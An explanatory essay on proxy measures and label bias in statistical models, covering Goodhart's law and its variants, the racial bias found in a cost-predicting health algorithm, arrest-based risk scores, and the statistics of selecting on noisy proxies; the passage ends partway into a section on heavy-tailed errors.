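# Proxy measures in statistical models, and why hidden models are harder to audit

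## Proxies, targets and hidden models

A proxy measure is a quantity that people record because the thing they care about is impossible or too expensive to record. Statistical models depend heavily on proxies because developers need many past cases with known outcomes to build a model, and the outcomes an organisation has on file are rarely the ones it would choose. For example, a school has exam marks but would like to know what its pupils have learned.

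In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company that runs a telephone helpline wants to hire people who will solve its customers' problems. The company has no record of problems solved, but it does know how many calls each past employee handled per hour. A developer therefore fits a model that predicts calls per hour from what people wrote on their application forms, and the company interviews the applicants with the highest predictions.

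The target is the quantity that a model's users care about, and often nobody can observe it directly. At the helpline, the target is how well a person solves customers' problems. The proxy is the measurable quantity they use in its place, which here is calls per hour. A label is the recorded outcome that a developer trains a model to predict. The label is usually the proxy, as it is at the helpline, but it can be the target, as in a model that forecasts rain from past records of rain. The score is the model's number for one person or case, so an applicant's score is their predicted calls per hour. The discrepancy is the proxy minus the target for a given case, with both on the same scale. An employee rated 70 out of 100 on calls per hour and 55 on problems solved has a discrepancy of +15.

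Some discrepancies are random. An employee may get easy callers one month and hard ones the next, and these differences cancel out over many employees. But suppose the helpline sends its billing disputes, which take a long time, to former bank clerks. The clerks average 65 on problems solved and 45 on calls per hour, while everybody else averages 55 on both. A model that reproduces the calls-per-hour averages exactly will rank the clerks lower, even though they score higher on problems solved. This is label bias, a systematic difference between the label and the target, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. The usual test, which compares the model's predictions with records kept out of the training data, will not reveal it either, because those records have the same average discrepancy of −20 for the clerks.

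### Goodhart's remark and its rewordings

The best-known warning about proxies came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they began to target monetary aggregates, which are different measures of the total money in an economy. As the economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), each country picked the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart quotes a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would account for some of the breakdowns, but Goodhart was struck that the worst ones came in the very aggregates that the authorities had chosen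 to target.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart restated the observation as a mock law: a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography of its research (1990) dates the conference to July and lists his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to the law. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) gives a stronger version, without "tend to", in which the regularity collapses whenever a government relies on it for control.

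Goodhart calls the line a humorous throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The evidence was thin, and some decline was to be expected whatever the central banks did next, because the steadiest of several records probably owes part of its steadiness to luck. But Goodhart reports, roughly, that the chosen aggregate became the worst of them, and a change in luck would tend only to bring it back in line with the others.

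The sentence that most people now quote came two decades later, from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the inspection of British universities, took the idea from Hoskin and wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Hoskin and Strathern use "target" for the number that people aim at. In the vocabulary above that number is the proxy, and so is a central bank's "monetary target".)

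People often use Goodhart's name for two related ideas. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes beyond Goodhart's remark. When schools chase test scores, for example, the scores lose their meaning and the teaching also gets worse. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives Campbell priority over Goodhart and treats the two discoveries as independent.

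According to the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, if a statistical relationship arose from how people behaved under one policy, economists cannot use it to predict the results of another, because people will change their behaviour when the policy changes. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, finds Lucas less pessimistic than Goodhart because Lucas offered economists a remedy, which is to build the likely reactions of rational people into the model.

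### Wrong from the start, or spoiled by use

Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is false. In the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Someone who wants to eliminate smallpox can target the number of infections. Davies thinks Goodhart's problem arose because the money supply was only a proxy for economic activity and prices. Most central banks have since switched to targeting inflation itself. Davies advises setting goals for the thing one cares about, even when a proxy is much easier to measure.

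This is mostly right, and it restores a point missing from the slogan, that Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities. The smallpox example is weaker than the thermostat because a district officer whose promotion depends on zero infections has a reason not to report one, while nothing in a room gains from a false temperature reading. The count the minister receives is then a proxy for infections again. Davies allows for this, and says that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

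People also quote the slogan about two largely unrelated faults. A proxy can be wrong before anyone acts on it, even if no one cheats or knows that the model exists. The helpline's call counts were too low for the former bank clerks from the first day. Similarly, an American health algorithm that predicted medical spending understated the needs of patients on whom less had been spent.

A proxy can also work until somebody uses it. In a second imaginary helpline, calls are assigned at random and the quick employees really are the good ones. The manager announces a bonus for calls per hour. Staff start to hang up before the problem is solved, the counts go up, and the link between speed and skill disappears. Raising a score without raising the target is called gaming. Steele gives an example in which nobody cheats. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June, and births a year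 or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but it depended on customs that held while people were free to buy rings.

The two faults require different checks. An investigator can find the first in records that predate the model, provided that someone has measured the target, or something closer to it, for at least a sample of cases. Records from before the bonus would show no problem at the second helpline, so someone has to keep measuring the target after the bonus is introduced. A better label fixes the first fault, but the second can return with any label that people can push up.

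### Four routes to a Goodhart effect

A Goodhart effect occurs when the link between a proxy and its target weakens because people select on the proxy, optimise it or use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these effects by how the link fails. The examples below come from that paper, except for the helpline.

| Route | What happens | Example |
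| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Whoever picks cases with a high proxy also picks cases with lucky errors. | The employee with the highest call count is probably good, and probably also had easy callers. |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its top readings no longer match the damage. |
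| Causal | The user of the proxy intervenes in the system and so changes the relationship. | A planner builds windmills where a model predicts wind, and the windmills alter the wind. |
| Adversarial | Other people, with aims of their own, respond to the proxy. | Officials in colonial India pay for dead cobras, and people breed cobras for the reward. |

(Manheim and Garrabrant are careful to call the cobra story a supposed one.)

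Regressional and extremal effects can arise just from picking the cases with the highest values, even if nobody reacts. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable, because any inexact measure contains some error, and selecting for the measure partly selects for that error. A causal effect requires the user of the proxy to change something in the world, and this can go wrong even when the user understood the original relationship perfectly. An adversarial effect requires a second party. These effects often occur together. Goodhart's monetary case looks like a mixture, since central banks intervened and the people and firms they were trying to influence adjusted. Goodhart adds that authorities who have announced a goal want to be seen to reach it, so they may ignore manipulation of the number by those they regulate.

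The table omits label bias. In all four rows, the link weakens because of what people do with the proxy, but the former bank clerks had a discrepancy of −20 before the company had interviewed any applicants. An inquiry that looks only for Goodhart effects can therefore clear a model whose label was wrong from the start.

### Who can look inside

In this example, the company could, in principle, discover its mistake, because it has the call counts, knows how it assigns billing disputes, and could ask customers whether their problems were solved. An applicant who gets a rejection letter has none of this information.

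An audit is an examination of a model by someone who did not build it and does not run it. What an auditor can do depends on what the owner lets the auditor see. With query-only access, also called black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. At the helpline, for example, the auditor could fill in a thousand imaginary application forms and read the scores. With inside access, or white-box access, the auditor can see the model's formula, its weights (the numbers that set how much each input counts) or, in a neural network, its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output). Development records are the label definition, training data, code, documentation and internal tests behind a model. An owner can hand over the model and withhold these records, or the reverse. An auditor at the helpline would learn from the formula that experience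 in a bank lowers the score, and from the records that the score is a forecast of calls per hour. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from queries alone.

Models can also be hard to understand for reasons other than an owner's refusal to disclose them. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, card-fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is the nature of machine-learning methods and the scale at which they operate, because of which even a specialist with the whole program may struggle to explain why it produced a given result.

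Secrecy and complexity matter most for auditing, because an auditor can hire the skills that an ordinary applicant lacks. They need different remedies. Secrecy ends when the owner discloses the information it withheld, and complexity is whatever opacity remains. A lender's secret scorecard may be only ten lines of arithmetic, while a neural network can be very hard to follow even if anyone can download its weights. Owners sometimes respond to complaints about secrecy by saying the model is complex, but a label definition is usually a sentence or two, which the model's complexity doesn't make harder to read.

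The mathematician Cathy O'Neil brought worries about proxies and secrecy together for a wide public in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). The models she attacks are opaque, unregulated and hard to contest, and they operate at a scale that multiplies any error. In one of her cases, a lending model rates a poor student as a bad risk because of his zip code. He loses the loan, and with it the education that might have got him out of poverty. The model uses his zip code as a proxy for his ability to repay, and it may be a bad proxy in his case. If he knew that it had counted against him, he could object and offer better evidence, but he knows only that the lender refused him. The lender doesn't find out whether it misjudged him either, since someone who never got a loan cannot show that he would have repaid it.

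A poor proxy does more harm when the people it affects cannot inspect the model, because they have a reason to look for the error and those who can see the model have little reason to. The reasoning is sound, but O'Neil argues from cases, and a case with both a poor proxy and a hidden model cannot show how much of the harm came from each. Owners can also defend secrecy on the grounds that an applicant who knows the formula can fill in the form to suit it.

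## Predicting a stand-in for the outcome that matters

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments with their doctor. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. The developer of such an algorithm has to turn the loose idea of helping the people who would gain most into a single number for each patient. This takes several steps, and an error at any of them can affect the score.

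### From a concept to a score

Benefit here means how much better a patient would do inside the programme than outside it. Nobody can record this directly, because no patient is both inside and outside at once. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, explain that health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so need becomes the target. This assumption may be wrong, since an extra nurse may do little for some very sick patients, and better predictions of need would not correct it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that developers judge most such prediction systems on accuracy, and that some accurate systems still fail to improve anyone's life. They cite an observational study suggesting that a Wisconsin system for identifying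 pupils at risk of dropping out had little or no effect on the pupils' success.

Next, the developer chooses a variable to represent the patient's need for care. Candidates include hospital admissions, the number of chronic illnesses and the amount spent on the patient's care. Most developers choose spending, which insurers record for everyone in the same units. This step often introduces label bias, because spending depends on how easily a patient can get care as well as on how sick the patient is.

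Recording the variable can then add more errors. A diagnosis in a medical record means that a doctor looked for a disease and found it. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that a label may therefore reflect too little testing when its users think it reflects disease. For example, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, consider a survey that asks people whether a doctor has told them they have diabetes, and assume that people without insurance need worse symptoms to get a diagnosis. If that is right, a model trained on the survey answers will underestimate the risk of uninsured people, even if everyone answers truthfully.

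Finally, the developer chooses the inputs and fits the model. The score is roughly the average label among past patients with similar inputs. This step can also go wrong if there are too few records or if past patients differ from present ones. Ordinary testing is good at finding the first problem and sometimes finds the second, but it does not find label bias.

### Why accuracy on held-out records cannot reveal label bias

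To see what the usual test on held-out records measures, let Y be the target, L the label, X the inputs and D the discrepancy, so that L = Y + D. A model trained to minimise squared error on the label will, with enough data, produce the average label for each combination of inputs:

E[L | X] = E[Y | X] + E[D | X]

E[L | X] is the average of L among people with inputs X. If the average discrepancy is the same for everybody, the score is off by a constant and the ranking of people doesn't change. If it varies with the inputs, the error in the score varies by the same amount.

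On the held-out records, the expected squared error of any score s(X) splits into two parts:

E[(s(X) − L)²] = E[Var(L | X)] + E[(s(X) − E[L | X])²]

The score affects only the last term, which is zero for the biased score E[L | X]. A score equal to the correct average, E[Y | X], would do worse on this test by the average of E[D | X]².

The helpline's former bank clerks average 65 on problems solved and 45 on calls per hour. A developer who knew the clerks' true average on problems solved and predicted 65 for them would be 20 points too high, on average, when tested against the recorded calls. This would add 400 to the average squared error for the clerks, or 40 to the average for all employees if one in ten is a former clerk. The company would therefore choose the model that better predicts calls, even though it is worse at predicting problems solved.

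Mikhaeil and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression. When the label's error is correlated with the inputs, a model trained on the label makes errors on the target that are also correlated with the inputs. They also show that this model's squared error on the target is at least the squared error of a model trained on the target plus a penalty that depends on how the label's error varies with the inputs and the target.

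Developers who worry about fairness often test whether the model is equally accurate for each group. This test uses the same label, so it also can't detect a difference between the label and the outcome that matters. Until 2019 this was mostly a theoretical argument, because outsiders rarely had both a large working algorithm and a separate measure of the target to compare it with.

### An algorithm that predicted spending

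Obermeyer and colleagues had both. Working with a large academic hospital, they gathered records from 2013 to 2015 on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients, all insured, who had reported their own race. The hospital used a commercial algorithm of a type that, by industry estimates, health organisations apply to about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims data, including the patient's age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to produce a risk score for the following year. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score were automatically put forward for the care programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

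The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, the Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and the White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At a given score, the Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as measured by laboratory results and blood pressure readings. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used earlier trials and long-term studies to estimate that these two gaps correspond to differences in the death rate of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

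When they made the same comparison for costs, the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. This comparison tests calibration, which requires patients with the same score R to have the same average outcome Y in both groups, or E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]. The algorithm roughly met this condition when Y was cost but not when Y was health, so even a careful auditor would have cleared it of racial bias if they had checked it against costs.

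The algorithm's label was total medical spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients had $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients, or $1,144 less after also adjusting for the particular illnesses. They had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test why, but they suggest some likely reasons. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor even when they have insurance, and some Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Because spending was lower relative to need for Black patients, a model that predicted spending well would reproduce that gap. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because the claims already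 reflected the difference in care.

To measure the problem, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap in health. They replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure, 46.5%, measures how large the gap was, not what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no forecast can know in advance. As the researchers describe it, the swaps also went in one direction only, so a sick White patient below the cut-off stayed there. Their next experiment is a better guide to what another label would achieve in practice.

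### Three labels, one method

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way and on the same patients, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table gives results for patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

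| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the models were similar in accuracy, which seems a little generous, since the patients picked by the chronic-conditions model accounted for about 40% more of the active chronic conditions than those picked by the cost model. But they are right to contrast this with the share of Black patients, which nearly doubled between the cost model and the chronic-conditions model. Someone looking only at the first column would have seen only a loss of accuracy.

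Human judgment did little to correct the error. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference, which is no evidence that it was more than chance. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

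Total cost looks like a poor label even for a health system that cares only about money, and avoidable cost would suit it better. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care programmes of this kind do not reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent the crises that put patients in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Many people in the industry seem to have taken the view that spending is close to the target, since health systems run these programmes partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries judged ten of the most widely used algorithms on how well they predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, but they point out that the algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs.

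The count of chronic illnesses used to measure need is also a proxy, since patients who rarely see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses. The Black patients in this sample made fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count may understate their illness. If it does, the true gap was larger than 26.3%. The laboratory results offer a partial check, because a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion, but it exists only if someone ordered the test.

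### The manufacturer's correction

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried to fix the model. They kept the patients, the inputs and the training method, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction as reported in the paper. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, gives 86% in its summary of the study, which does not match the paper's counts.

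This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, because little else changed. It is weaker evidence about what happened to patients afterwards, because the figure comes from a first experiment on the manufacturer's data. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still developing a version for general use. Some of the gap remained, perhaps because cost was still part of the index.

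The researchers could explain the disparity because they had unusual access to the hospital's data, though they did not need the model's internal weights. The data contained the scores, the inputs, the definition of the label, and the patients' later costs and health. With only the scores and health records, they could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but they would have had to guess why. Because they knew that the label was cost, they could check whether the algorithm predicted costs correctly and whether costs understated need, and then train models on other labels.

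They got this access from a user of the algorithm, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis. Patients, by contrast, could not even tell from the published study whether the algorithm had scored them. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the study named neither the algorithm nor its developer, and eight leading health insurers declined to comment on the findings.

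### When an extra input makes the score worse

Often there is no better label to switch to. Police record arrests, for example, but nobody has a complete record of crimes. In the United States, judges deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial often see a risk score that predicts future arrests or convictions, though their concern is the danger to the public.

Arrests depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites two studies that compared enforcement with behaviour. Beckett and colleagues used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering illegal drugs in Seattle, and found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. Cai and colleagues estimated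 speeding from mobile phone movements, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after they adjusted for how much people sped.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the usual advice to give a model every available input can fail when the label is a proxy. The advice assumes that useful inputs will improve the predictions and useless ones will have no effect. A developer who has to use a proxy label therefore can't count on more inputs to make up for it.

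Suppose that a model already has inputs X, and its developer is thinking of adding Z. Let s₁ = E[L | X] be the score without Z, and s₂ = E[L | X, Z] the score with it. Both are predictions of the label. Their theorem gives the change in squared error on the target:

E[(s₂ − Y)²] − E[(s₁ − Y)²] = (E[Var(L | X)] − E[Var(L | X, Z)]) − 2 E[Cov(s₂, Y | X)]

A positive result means that adding Z made the predictions of the target worse. The bracket is the amount by which Z reduces squared error on the label. It is never negative, and it adds to the larger model's error on the target because Z spreads out the scores, and extra spread increases the error unless it follows the target. The last term measures how closely it does. If, among people with the same X, the larger model's score is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the target, adding Z can only make the predictions worse.

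Their corollary gives a simpler rule for a single input Z that enters the score linearly, as s₂ = f(X) + cZ with c not zero. Adding Z harms prediction of the target when, given the other inputs, Z is uncorrelated with the target or its correlation with the target has the opposite sign from its correlation with the label.

Opposite signs are enough to cause harm, but they aren't necessary. For a linear score, rearranging the equation shows that Z helps only if its covariance with the target, given X, has the same sign as its covariance with the label and is more than half as large. An input can therefore do harm if it is very informative about the label but only slightly informative about the target.

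### The arrest example in numbers

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel illustrate the result with an artificial population. Each person has a level of criminal behaviour and a level of arrests in each of two periods, and lives in a neighbourhood with more or less policing. All of these variables have mean 0 and variance 1. In the case used here, neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. The only links are from policing to arrests, from behaviour to arrests, and from past behaviour to future behaviour, each with a strength of 0.4. The figures below are calculated from equations in the appendix to their 2023 preprint and are not estimates for any real city.

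The correlations come from multiplying the links along each path and adding the results. Past and future arrests are connected through the neighbourhood (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and through behaviour (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064), so their correlation is 0.224. Past arrests and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Neighbourhood has a correlation of 0.4 with arrests in either period and 0 with behaviour.

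A model that predicts future arrests from past arrests alone gives past arrests a weight of 0.224. Its squared error is 1 − 0.224² = 0.950 for future arrests and 1 + 0.224² − 2 × 0.224 × 0.16 = 0.978 for future behaviour. When the developer adds neighbourhood to the model, the weight on past arrests falls to 0.076 and neighbourhood gets a weight of +0.370.

| Inputs to a model trained on arrests | Squared error on future arrests | Squared error on future behaviour |
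| --- | --- | --- |
| None (everyone gets the average) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Past arrests | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.835 | 1.140 |

Adding neighbourhood as an input raises the model's error on behaviour by 0.162, and the model then predicts behaviour less well than if it gave everyone the same score. Under the theorem, 0.115 of that increase comes from the extra spread in the scores and the remaining 0.047 from the spread running in the wrong direction. The developer can only test the model against arrests, where neighbourhood cuts the error by 0.115 and so looks like an excellent input.

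The model trained on arrests gives neighbourhood a weight with the wrong sign for predicting behaviour. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences, because where there are more police, it takes fewer offences to build up the same record. We should therefore expect that person to commit fewer offences in future but be arrested more often. The best linear predictor of behaviour from these two inputs gives past arrests a weight of +0.190 and neighbourhood a weight of −0.076, with a squared error of 0.970. Neighbourhood therefore does contain a little information about behaviour.

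These results depend a good deal on this version's assumption that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Under the same equations, the signs stop being opposite once the link from neighbourhood to behaviour passes about 0.09. Adding neighbourhood still does harm until that link reaches about 0.38, nearly as strong as the link from policing to arrests, and helps beyond that point.

### What happens with real records

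Nobody knows the strength of that link in a real city, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues do not claim to. They took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019, with real data on age, past arrests, location and later arrests, and invented the later offences. In their formula, the log-odds that a person offends again are

−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

where Z is 1 if the arrest took place in a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The number ρ is a guess about how location relates to offending among people of the same age and record. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending again outside such a district. If ρ is −0.5, the chance inside one is 31%.

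They then trained models on the real later arrests, with and without location, and tested them on the invented offences. The model without location did better when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Nobody could tell from the arrest records which case was real. A developer therefore needs some theory about crime and policing to decide whether to include location, which the kitchen-sink approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

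In health care, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check the predictions against a measure closer to the target. They used the data released with the study of the health-cost algorithm to train two models to predict future costs. The larger model had 150 inputs. The smaller left out past costs and demographic variables such as age, sex and race, and its 128 inputs all described the patient's current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients for every size of programme they tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

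Both models had the same faulty label, so the choice of inputs alone made the difference. Past costs predict future costs well partly because they show who tends to get treatment, and without them the model had to rely more on who was ill. However, to protect patients' privacy, the original researchers released synthetic records that imitate the relationships in the real ones. The result also depends on a count of diagnoses, which has the weakness described above.

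Other models also have inputs that measure how much people use health care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None is relevant to strokes, but all are more common in the records of people who see doctors often.

### When more information still helps

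None of this means that small models are better in general. If the label differs from the target only by random noise, the usual advice is correct. In their preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for a label L = Y + S, where S is independent of the inputs. The average of S is then the same for everyone, so

E[L | X, Z] = E[Y | X, Z] + E[S]

and the model learns the correct prediction plus a constant. Adding Z can improve the prediction of the target or leave it unchanged, but it can't make it worse. At a helpline that assigned all its calls at random, an employee's count would contain a good deal of luck, but the luck would have nothing to do with what they wrote on the application form. The company could safely use every answer on it.

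The condition is demanding because the noise has to be independent of every input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues say that label bias is present in virtually all real-world uses of these algorithms. They give examples but no count, so "virtually all" is a judgment, but it is hard to think of a social record that doesn't depend at all on who the person is or where they live. Even with label bias, an input will usually still help if it is strongly related to the target and is related to the label in the same direction.

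Dropping a harmful input also discards any useful information it contains. In the arrest example, the model without neighbourhood had a squared error of 0.978 on behaviour, and the best use of both inputs would reduce this to 0.970. Mikhaeil and colleagues try to recover that kind of gain with a measurement model, which treats the target as an unknown quantity and describes how it gives rise to the label. In the arrest example, the model would treat arrests as the result of both behaviour and policing, and use the arrests to estimate behaviour. They report that this can predict the target better than a model that leaves the input out.

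The gain depends on information that is not in the arrest records. Mikhaeil and colleagues' model needs fairly precise assumptions about how strongly behaviour leads to arrest, how much behaviour differs between neighbourhoods, and how much it varies within them. When developers lack this knowledge, Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest running the model under a range of assumptions to see how much the predictions change. If they change a lot, the arrest label is not enough to justify the score, and the accuracy test would not have revealed this.

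## Why the highest scores overstate the target

Label bias favours some groups over others, but random error causes a different problem, which appears only when someone picks out the highest scores. At a helpline that assigns calls at random, an employee's calls per hour depend on skill and luck. The ten employees with the highest counts tend to have had good luck, so their counts overstate their skill.

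Researchers usually write this as

M = G + error

where G (for goal) is the target, M (for measure) is the proxy, and the error is the discrepancy. Because a high error raises M, anyone who selects for high M also selects for high error, even if nobody games the measure. This is the regressional effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth and the winner pays too much.

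### The normal case in numbers

Suppose the target and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and the target has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5. The proxy then has variance 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and a standard deviation of √1.5 = 1.225. Its correlation with the target is 1/1.225 = 0.82, which most organisations would consider good.

The company promotes the 1% of employees with the highest counts. In any normal distribution, the top 1% begins 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. The average of this group is 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, which is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff divided by the share selected (0.02665/0.01). The promoted employees therefore average 2.665 × 1.225 = 3.26 on the proxy.

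The target accounts for 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of the proxy's variance. With normal variables, it also accounts for two-thirds of any given score, on average:

E[G | M] = (2/3)M

So the promoted employees average 2.18 on the target, and the other 1.1 or so of their average score is luck. If the company counted their calls again the next year, with fresh luck, their scores would average about 2.18.

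The company can correct the overstatement by multiplying every score by two-thirds, but this doesn't change who gets promoted. If it could see skill directly, the top 1% it promoted would average 2.67. Luck in the counts lowers that average by about 0.49, and only a better measure would recover the difference.

The correlation also falls. Within the top 1%, the variance of the proxy shrinks to

1.5 × (1 + 2.32635 × 2.66521 − 2.66521²) = 1.5 × 0.0969 = 0.145

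Employees with the same count still differ in skill, with a variance of 0.5/1.5 = 0.333, and selecting on counts does nothing to reduce this. The target's variance within the group is therefore (2/3)² × 0.145 + 0.333 = 0.398. Its covariance with the proxy is (2/3) × 0.145 = 0.097, which gives

correlation = 0.097/√(0.145 × 0.398) = 0.40

A company that compared its counts with skill only among people it had already promoted would find this weak correlation and might drop a useful measure.

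### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

A falling correlation is therefore poor evidence that selection does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) distinguish the correlation from the target's expected value, and define four outcomes by what happens as the cut-off on the proxy rises without limit.

| Outcome | Correlation among the selected cases | Expected target among the selected cases |
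| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | Stays above zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The helpline's promotions are a benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this holds for normal variables even when the error is correlated with the target, provided that the target has the larger variance. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high cut-off m,

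E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Corr(G, M | M > m) ≈ (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²))

These formulas are limits, and they are only rough approximations at the cut-offs organisations use. In the example, the top 1% begins at m = 2.85. At that point, the first formula gives 1.90, while the exact value is 2.18. The second gives a correlation of 0.61, while the exact value is 0.40.

The condition on the variances ensures that a + c is positive. If a + c were negative, selection would lower the target, but the proxy would also be negatively correlated with the target across the whole population. So when target and error are jointly normal, a proxy that is useful overall is also useful among the highest scores.

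Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a positive covariance between error and target lowers the expected target. This holds at a fixed cut-off, but most organisations have a fixed number of places, which can reverse the effect. In the helpline example, a covariance of +0.3 would raise the top 1%'s average on the target from 2.18 to 2.39, and a covariance of −0.3 would lower it to 1.97.

### What a heavy tail does

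Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. A value at least eight standard deviations above the mean is about 50 billion times rarer than one at least four above it. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential rate as the value grows. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, an error twice as large is only eight times rarer, however large x is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is most likely because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

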